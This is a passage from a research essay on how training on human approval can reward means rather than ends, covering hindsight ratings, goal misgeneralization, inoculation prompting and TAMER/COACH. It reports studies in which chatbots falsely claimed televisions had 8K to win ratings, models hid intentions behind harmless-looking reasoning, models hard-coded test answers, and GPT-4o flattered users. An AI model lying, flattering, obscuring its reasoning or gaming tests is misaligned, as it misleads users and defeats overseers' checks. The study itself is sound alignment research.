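Rewarding the minimum of the step scores is a fairly good way to express the wish that every step be sound, provided that the learner also has to produce an answer. Rewarding their sum instead asks for as many sound steps as possible, which hardly anyone wants. Trainers can also avoid the sum by using approval to guide each step without adding it up over time, as a method called MONA does.

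There is evidence that rewarding answers alone doesn't produce sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that outcome supervision led to about as many right answers as process supervision, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on answers alone made its answers more faithful to the passage but its reasoning less so. Their method, which scores sentences, reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers from 21% to 7.5%.

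Nie and colleagues also tested whether false reasoning does any harm when the answer is right. They took unsupported sentences from a model's reasoning and had another language model write new questions based on them. The first model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. That figure overstates the usual risk, because Nie and colleagues kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each case. Still, the result suggests that part of the value of sound reasoning is instrumental too, since a false belief that does no harm in one answer can cause an error in another.

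Rewarding visible reasoning carries its own risk, whether people want the reasoning as a means or as an end. Yang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which light pressure on a model's written reasoning could improve its performance, but heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning taught models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text. A person who wanted reasoning they could check would then have a record that did not show how the model reached its answer.

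## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

A person who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't yet used what she bought, so her rating is partly a forecast of its value. If she rates the assistant again after the product arrives, she can take into account how the purchase turned out.

In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer insists on a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. One trained chatbot tells her falsely that two of them do, while another tells her the truth. The paper scores the customer's result as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature she required. If it has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any qualifying option divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1.

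If the false answer leaves her 95% sure that she has found the cheapest 8K television, she expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

| The assistant's answer | What she does | Score she expects after the chat | Score she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of them have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.90 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

If her ratings follow these scores, training on the early rating favours the false answer and training on the late rating favours the true one.

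### A forecast that the learner can change

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* allows for people being wrong about where a step leads. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often prefer unfinished behaviour because they imagine it continuing well. An assistant can therefore cause this kind of mistake, earning approval by making the future look better without improving it.

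Liang and colleagues express this with two averages. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the chat, s the true state of the world (such as which televisions have 8K), and EU(s, z) her expected utility if the world is in state s and she acts on z.

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states she believes possible, given z.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that a world model predicts. A world model is a program that predicts outcomes, in this case a language model.

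The chat can raise foresight value either by leading the user to a better choice or by making her more optimistic about the same choice. If the world model predicts outcomes without seeing the chat, her optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value, so the assistant can raise it only by changing what she does.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But the errors may depend on what the customer buys. If the world model wrongly predicts that every television of one brand has 8K, the assistant can still earn high ratings by steering customers to that brand.

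They also prove a bound on how much a rater misses by not waiting longer. If she sees N steps after the chat, and the reward per step varies within a range of width w, her comparison of two outcomes is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · w / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and w = 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It is calculated as if she ignores everything after the last step she sees, but she would probably forecast it, and the assistant could influence that forecast too.

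### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), on simulated consultations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and chose which of two chatbots had given better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of consultation.

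In one version, the simulated customer compared the chatbots right after the chats. In another, called partial hindsight, the customer first learned how its own purchase had turned out, but not what the other options were like.

With immediate feedback, the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Only a purchase that fails the requirement scores below 0, so at least 71% of the customers must have made such a purchase. With partial hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

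Those results come from PPO, an algorithm that repeatedly generates new answers and adjusts the chatbot to raise their predicted rating. Immediate feedback did less damage with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons, but utility was still −0.51. The chatbot seems to have done more harm when it had more chances to find answers that pleased the simulated customer.

Ratings given with partial hindsight can also miss a chatbot's false claims. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. When she learned that its racks were adjustable, she had no reason to complain, because nobody had told her about the cheaper machine.

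### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use one of two shopping chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

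| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot was much more useful. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

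The purchases were imaginary, and the "outcome" was a message about a requirement the researchers had assigned. People who bought nothing got no new information, so if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they had no reason to lower their rating. The study tested chatbots trained on simulated feedback, so it doesn't show how well training on people's own late ratings would work.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on immediate feedback made models more indifferent to the truth. It tested the models from Liang and colleagues' experiments, so it extends their finding but doesn't independently replicate it.

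### Late feedback in deployed systems

Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which Claude wrote a user's entire message to a romantic partner, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

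The share of positive ratings was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they later regretted. This is unsurprising, because the researchers partly relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. The result for users who had adopted false beliefs is more informative. Their conversations received more approval than average, presumably because most of these users hadn't noticed the mistake. A late rating can therefore correct a forecast only if the person has found out what happened.

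OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Neither statement explains the measurements or reports whether they helped.

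What programmers do after receiving a code suggestion can help show whether it was useful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes rewarding a suggestion if the user accepts it within 10 seconds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes using slower feedback. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses, which usually arrive within an hour of an edit. In a test on live users, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The test didn't compare slow feedback with fast feedback, so the delay may not explain the gains.

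Composer also learned to avoid bad outcomes by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Waiting for the outcome before giving a rating doesn't help if the learner can earn more reward by preventing there from being an outcome. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

### Praise that arrives a fraction of a second late

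Timing also matters when a person watches a robot and reacts as quickly as she can. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it concerns. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so praise arrived about 6 to 24 actions late. If the robot turned correctly and then began to drift, praise for the turn could reinforce the drift instead.

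Their COACH algorithm has two ways of dealing with this. A delay parameter, d, shifts feedback back to the action taken d steps earlier. An eligibility trace then spreads some of it to the actions before that. The trace, e, is a running record of how to change the policy to make recent actions more likely, and older entries shrink by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇log π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

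Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, ∇log π is the change to them that makes an action more likely, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the update.

Suppose praise arrives at step 100, with d = 6 and λ = 0.9. Step 94 gets full credit, step 93 gets 0.9 and step 84 gets about 0.35. If the trainer was slow and meant step 76, that step gets only 0.15, less than any of the 18 steps after it. With λ = 0.99 it would get 0.83, but many other steps would get similar credit, so step 76 would hardly stand out. COACH therefore keeps several traces with different values of λ and lets the trainer choose how far back the feedback reaches.

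The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. A delay of 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, worked for the original COACH. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues used a delay of one step, or just over a second, in Minecraft. They also divided the agent's experience into windows that each ended with a piece of feedback, so one judgement could cover a whole sequence of actions. TAMER instead weights recent steps by a probability distribution over possible delays (*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, 2021).

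All these methods assume that feedback concerns the past. The players in Sophie's Kitchen who rewarded an empty bowl wanted the robot to pick it up next, so shifting their praise backwards would credit an unrelated action. Correct timing also doesn't settle whether praise means reward or advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under either meaning, or when feedback marks whether an action matches the desired policy. They proved that a variant called E-COACH converges under all three meanings.

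### Blame, luck and simulators

Longer delays make it harder to assign credit. Suppose an assistant makes a false claim in the third of ten replies, and the customer gives it a poor rating when the television arrives. A trace with λ = 0.9 per reply assigns about twice as much blame to the polite goodbye at the end as to the false claim. Spreading the blame equally would reduce the goodbye's share but would still penalize all nine harmless replies.

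*RELACE* (2026) tries to determine how much credit each of a language agent's actions deserves. After a task ends, it adds the final outcome to the context of each earlier action and compares the probability the model assigns to that action with and without the outcome. The credit can differ between actions, but it depends on the model's own estimates of which actions go with which outcomes.

Luck can also affect a late rating. Suppose a television has a 30% chance of being the cheapest one with 8K, and no other option qualifies. Buying it has an expected utility of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so buying nothing is better, yet 3 in 10 buyers will be delighted with the advice to buy it. Averaging over many customers removes most of this luck, but a 5-point scale can't show how bad a rare disaster is. If an assistant advises 1,000 people to skip home insurance and one loses a house, 999 ratings of 5 and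 one of 1 average 4.996. People who were advised to buy insurance and never used it might well give a 4. Here, an early rating from someone who understands the risk could be the better guide.

People's regret may depend on more than the outcome. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), participants preparing and analysing data reported a median regret of 5.0 about relying on guidance attributed to AI, compared with 2.0 for guidance attributed to an expert.

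Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but it works only as well as the simulator predicts people and events. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small base model to simulate outcomes, utility after PPO training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But it is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K and much harder to simulate whether a course leads to a better job.

Their simulated customer also agreed with the majority of real participants about which chatbot was better in all ten scenarios they checked. Ten is a small sample, and a simulator that was right only 75% of the time would agree in all ten about 6% of the time. *TellOnce* (2026) used a harder test, with 357 moments when AI researchers had corrected a coding agent. The simulated user recovered the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time.

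### An outcome can still be a means

Even a fully informed rating given after the outcome doesn't show whether the person wanted that outcome for its own sake. A customer pleased with her 8K television may love sharp pictures, or she may need them to edit films for a living. Liang and colleagues could treat the resolution as the end because they had assigned it as a requirement. For a real customer, getting the television is another intermediate step, and her rating that day is partly a prediction of how satisfied she will be with it over years of use.

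Similarly, Alice could rate her assistant after a good health check instead of after dinner. Her approval would then be better evidence that the vegetables had helped, but she might give the same rating whether or not she enjoyed eating them. To find out whether she did, the assistant would still have to see if she ordered vegetables once a pill could keep her healthy.

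## How a trained policy can come to pursue the means

A policy can learn to pursue a means even when the reward is correct. The corridor learner, for example, heads for s2 because the goal always lay just past it in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a policy in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including one in which the agent pursued a means.

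### Keys and chests

The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, and each key it finds lets it open one more. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, it can again open at most three chests, but it can use only three of the keys.

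In the test mazes, the trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. Its average return was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

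They describe this behaviour but don't count how often it happened. They did count in another maze experiment, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The keys experiment bears more directly on means and ends, but its evidence is weaker.

An agent that cared only about chests would also collect too many keys if it relied on the rule, always true in training, that a key was worth a chest. The agent didn't learn during the test, so it couldn't find out that the rule no longer held. Its attempts to reach keys it already had count against this explanation, though the network may simply have reacted to any picture of a key. The experiment shows that the agent kept pursuing a means after it had lost its use, but not whether the agent wanted keys or was mistaken about what they were worth.

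### What the reward left undecided

The reward in this experiment was correct in both kinds of maze. But in training the agent never had more keys than it needed, so pursuing every key never reduced its reward. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, for example because the agent encounters it more often. The agent has to collect a key before it opens each chest, and when chests are plentiful, finding keys is most of the task.

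*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. Suppose that 1% of training mazes have surplus keys, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return. A policy that plays perfectly in the ordinary mazes and fails completely in those with surplus keys loses 0.01 on average, so training may stop with that policy. If every maze after training has surplus keys, the policy fails every time.

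The theorem shows only what training can produce. In practice, a few informative examples can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps its way to a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

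Designers often don't know which variation matters, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training the agent on levels that a second program picks because the agent's regret is highest there. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, the program moves the cheese. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within 0.01 of the best return on any mix of levels the program could have chosen. Existing methods only approximate this kind of training. In their experiments, agents trained with these methods misgeneralized less than agents trained the ordinary way, but sometimes still failed.

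The remedy also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and it may be slow to correct a mistake that reduces the reward only slightly. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of everything after it by only about 5%. For the loss to be larger, the program would have to find mazes where the detours are long or the agent runs out of time.

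### When it pays to build in a means

A designer may also have good reason to make a learner pursue a means for its own sake. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask what reward evolution would give an animal that has to learn during its lifetime. They separate fitness, which measures the animal's success, from the reward built into it, and then search for the reward that leads to the highest fitness.

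In one simulation, an animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty animal can't eat, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These were the rewards in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
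|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst in this way. The penalty had to be the right size, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough, which is the same failure as staying on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

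In another simulation, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function made opening a box less unpleasant than the animal's usual hungry state. The animal therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and could feed itself as soon as food appeared.

Such rewards help because the animal is a limited learner. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varied how far ahead a simulated bird could plan as it looked for worms in three corridors. The bird got an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, but once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, a reward for eating alone worked just as well.

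When a bird couldn't see a worm until it stood on it, a bird rewarded only for eating ate less than one worm per 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random ate about 60. With the best mixture of rewards, a bird ate about 745, although that mixture gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. A bird that planned properly and kept track of where it had already looked ate about 1,150.

These results explain why evolution might produce animals that enjoy exploring for its own sake. They don't show that a policy turns means into ends while it learns, because in both papers the researchers chose the reward before the learner's life began. The results also suggest that a better planner has less need for a built-in reward for means. But a learner that comes to want a means while its abilities are limited won't necessarily stop wanting it when it improves.

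### Praise that outlasts the caregiver

A learner can also build its own reward from other people's approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulate a learner whose caregiver eventually leaves. The learner has 20 steps to find a green square on a small grid with three obstacles. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square.

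After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, an ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square, because moving forward still carried a penalty and no longer brought any reward. Another learner had used those 6,000 episodes to train a separate network to predict the caregiver's reward. Once the caregiver left, this learner rewarded itself with the network's predictions and kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed. This learner resembles Allen, who kept writing clear sentences after his mentor stopped reading them.

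The internal reward also let the learner adapt. After training with one obstacle, it continued to learn alone on grids with five, and did significantly better there than a policy that had stopped learning. But when the researchers trained the predicting network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more internal reward while reaching the square less often. In one example it walked in loops. The fault was in the learned reward, which the policy optimised successfully.

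In a further simulation, a boulder blocked another agent's way to the square, and the learner had to move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other agent arrived, and the learner went on helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might more naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder. They predict, but did not test, that the learner would then take moving boulders to be the goal unless it could work out why the caregiver approved.

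The ordinary learner's behaviour suggests a limit on how long a learner will pursue a useless means. It gave up a disadvantageous habit because it was still learning when the reward stopped. The agent that collected surplus keys had stopped learning before the test. With further training in mazes full of keys, it might have stopped collecting the surplus, but a policy that people deploy without further training doesn't get that correction.

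### Do means harden into ends?

A means that helps with many kinds of task may be more likely than others to become an end. Suppose a system trains on 100 kinds of task, each with a different end, and having more money helps with 90 of them. Training then reinforces getting money in 90 kinds of task but reinforces each end in only one. The system might come to seek money whatever its task.

This is a conjecture, and varied training also makes the outcome less likely. The system can learn from the other ten kinds of task that money isn't always worth having, provided that pursuing it there lowers the reward. The CoinRun result suggests that even a small share of such cases can make a large difference. The most worrying means would be one that was useful or harmless throughout training and became harmful only afterwards.

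A system that holds a goal as a means should behave differently from one that holds the same goal as an end. An agent that wants keys only to open chests will stop collecting them when it has enough. It won't smash a chest to get a key, and if a partner is opening chests too, it will leave some keys where the partner can find them. An agent that wants something as a means also cares about everything else the end requires. An agent that wants keys for their own sake has no reason to hold back in these ways.

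This contrast supports a proposal to build systems whose goals all behave like means, so that they avoid getting in the way of other goals. But that restraint comes from keeping track of what the means is for. The agent in the maze didn't stop collecting keys when it had enough, so any connection it had made between keys and chests didn't govern its behaviour. The proposal would need a training method that keeps the connection between means and end intact, and the argument for it doesn't include one.

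Learned goals may not divide neatly into means and ends. People start with a few wants, find methods of satisfying them, and build further plans on those methods, until giving up one of those methods would disrupt everything that depends on it. It may be more accurate to ask how easily one goal gives way to another than which goals are ends.

The CoinRun results give some support to this doubt. The agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates value. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall and the other part to move right, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

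The distinction still helps predict whether a learner will keep pursuing something after it stops being useful. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and stop when they no longer need the money. Trained systems can be tested in the same way, though the results are a matter of degree. Researchers could measure how long a detour an agent makes for a useless key, or how much further training it takes before the agent leaves the key alone. These measurements would be useful even if nothing inside the agent corresponds exactly to an end.

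### Stating the reason in the training prompt

With language models, researchers can also influence what a policy learns by including a reason for the behaviour in the training prompt. When a model learns to write code by passing tests, passing is a means to working software, but the model can also pass by cheating, for example by writing out the expected answers. If cheating earns reward, the model may go on to cheat elsewhere.

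*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an instruction to cheat during training, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and leaving it out when people use the model. The instruction gives the model a reason to cheat that applies only when someone asks it to. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes the technique as giving a bad action a context in which it is benign.

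A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, shows the effect in a toy example. The researchers trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capitals, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the model answered in English but still used capitals, which the prompt had not mentioned.

The proposed mechanism is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the behaviour likely. Wichers and colleagues sketch this mathematically. In the simplest case, training raises the rate of cheating by the same number of percentage points with and without the instruction. Suppose that before training, the model cheats 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. If training with the instruction raises the 90% to 100%, it adds 10 points, so the model ends up cheating 15% of the time without the instruction. If a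 weaker instruction gets the model to cheat only 30% of the time before training, training adds 70 points, and the final rate without the instruction is 75%.

The instruction therefore has to bring out the bad behaviour before training starts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to do this, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

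The technique succeeded in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the test. Both models cheated nearly 100% of the time with an extra sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. The paper concludes that they hadn't deeply internalised the cheating.

But the models may have learned to respond to the sentence rather than the reason it gives. In *Countdown-Code* the sentence, as printed, was "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly", which hardly explains why cheating would be acceptable. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed phrase in the training prompts, because the model ties what it learns to that phrase. This effect varied in size with the setup. Rewording the prompts from one example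 to the next sometimes restored good habits that a fixed prompt had suppressed, but it often let through more bad ones too.

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from models trained to write insecure code. This training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the paper with the Spanish example, trained such models with a prompt calling them malicious and evil. They behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even "You write secure code" could do so. A model that had understood the reason for its training should have treated the last two prompts differently.

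Even so, Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites work showing that the method only partially protects against cheating that arises during reinforcement learning.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that explanations matter. Before the usual training in good behaviour, they trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written account of how the model should behave. Two models could then end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed, even though their later training was identical. A phrase added to the later training therefore can't explain the difference.

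A model with different values may still not know when a means no longer serves its end. To test whether it does, researchers could reward two models for the same intermediate step, such as running a slow check before each answer, and explain to only one of them that the check catches a particular kind of error. They could then give both models tasks where that error can't occur. If only the model given the explanation stopped running the check, that model would have learned the step as a means.

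## Learning from approval without adding it up over time

A learner that only has to choose its next step doesn't need to know whether a person approved of a step as a means or as an end. People's approvals mostly take account of what a step leads to, so the action they approve of most is already a guess at the best one. The learner can take that action and then choose again from wherever it ends up. Because it never adds approvals together, it gains nothing by going back to collect the same approval twice.

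Suppose a trainer in the corridor rates each action by its value. At s2, entering the goal gets 1 and staying gets 0.9. A learner that adds up ratings with a discount factor of 0.9 estimates a total of 9 from staying forever, so it stays, whereas a learner that takes the highest-rated action enters the goal. The second learner would still enter the goal if the ratings were advantages, even if they were all 0.2 too high, because only the order of the ratings within each state affects its choice.

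The rule works only if the feedback ranks the actions correctly. It fails with the dog trainers who praised any step onto a path tile, because they gave steps toward home and steps away from it the same score.

### TAMER and COACH

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built the TAMER framework on this greedy rule. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe its three parts. The first spreads each piece of feedback over the last few actions, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The second fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback for action a in state s. The third picks the action with the highest prediction:

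a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

An ordinary reinforcement learner would add the value of the next state, multiplied by the discount factor γ, before comparing actions, so TAMER is the special case in which γ is 0. This makes learning much easier, because fitting a model to labelled examples is simpler than planning ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a learned advantage in the same way in their grid worlds, but estimated it from choices between clips.

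COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their finding that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, adjusts a policy directly. A standard result in reinforcement learning says that a policy's expected return rises if each action becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage over the current policy. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of that advantage. Without the delay and the eligibility trace, the update given earlier becomes

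θ ← θ + α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

where θ again defines the policy and ∇log π(a | s) is the change that makes action a more likely. An advantage already counts everything that follows the action, so COACH has nothing left to add up.

If the corridor learner flips a coin at s1 to decide whether to step forward or stay, and a larger θ makes stepping forward more likely, then ∇log π is +0.5 for stepping forward and −0.5 for staying. The advantages of the two actions are about +0.07 and −0.07. Either action therefore raises θ by about 0.035α, so the learner becomes more likely to step forward whichever one it tries. If a trainer gave +1 to both actions, the updates would raise and lower θ equally often, so the learner wouldn't improve or come to prefer staying.

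The eligibility trace brings back some of the adding up. With a trace, an action at step t also gets part of the credit for later feedback, and over time its total credit is

fₜ + λfₜ₊₁ + λ²fₜ₊₂ + …

This has the same form as a discounted return, with λ in place of the discount factor. Lengthening the trace to allow for a slow trainer also makes the learner count more of the praise that comes later.

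### Chatbots that learn one reply at a time

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences already fits this pattern. A conversation has many turns, but the training optimises each reply as if nothing followed it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the reward model's score is a reward, this is strange, because a user cares how the rest of the conversation goes. If the score is an advantage, it includes the rater's view of what the reply will lead to, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is the correct way to use it.

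On this reading, chatbots have been fairly safe from one kind of confusion between means and ends because developers didn't add up the scores across turns.

### Positive circuits

People's feedback is unsuited to adding up over time partly because so much of it is positive. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

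With so much praise, some loop in the task will probably give a net positive reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit, another name for a positive cycle. It does most harm in a task that ends at the goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise. If a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A trainer who can press a key for +1 would struggle to make the goal worth more than 50.

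Knox and Stone tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), using 19 models of human feedback from the earlier hill-climbing study, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on each model with different discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The agents with a discount factor of 1 earned more predicted human reward per attempt than those with 0, but drove worse.

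The trainers in that study had taught short-sighted agents, and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. So in the second test, 42 Mechanical Turk workers each trained a live agent with one of five discount factors. The agent was a simulated robot that needed at least 19 moves to reach water in a maze of 30 squares. Knox and Stone counted a trainer as fully successful if the robot reached the water five times within 300 steps. Their significance tests fit these counts of successful trainers: 10 of 10 with a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 with 0.7, 5 of 10 with 0.9 and 1 of 7 with 1.

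Trainers of the far-sighted robots did become more negative. Most of those working with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But this didn't prevent positive circuits, which appeared in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers across all five groups, including half of the trainers who were mostly negative.

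### Starting again instead of finishing

Another possible fix, besides making the robot short-sighted, is to change what happens at the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone had the robot return to the start and keep earning feedback, so reaching the water no longer meant losing future praise. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so generally positive feedback does less harm.

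They repeated the experiment with 107 trainers. With discount factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 1, the numbers who succeeded were 19 of 23, 14 of 20 and 12 of 23. Better trainers don't explain the improvement. With a discount factor of 0, the two versions of the task are the same to the robot, and the new trainers did somewhat worse there than the old ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

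This fix doesn't always work. The three-state task in Marklund and colleagues' example never ends either, yet a slightly conflated proxy still keeps the learner at the means. Removing the finish takes away the penalty for finishing, but it doesn't help if people praise the loop more generously than the route. Knox and Stone's trainers evidently praised the route enough.

Their robot also had an advantage that few learners have, because it knew the map and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move. In a further experiment, Knox and Stone instead used a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot, as learners have to do in larger tasks. The median number of moves before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, whose estimated value was still 0. They recommend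 short-sighted learning for present applications and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

### Foresight from the overseer

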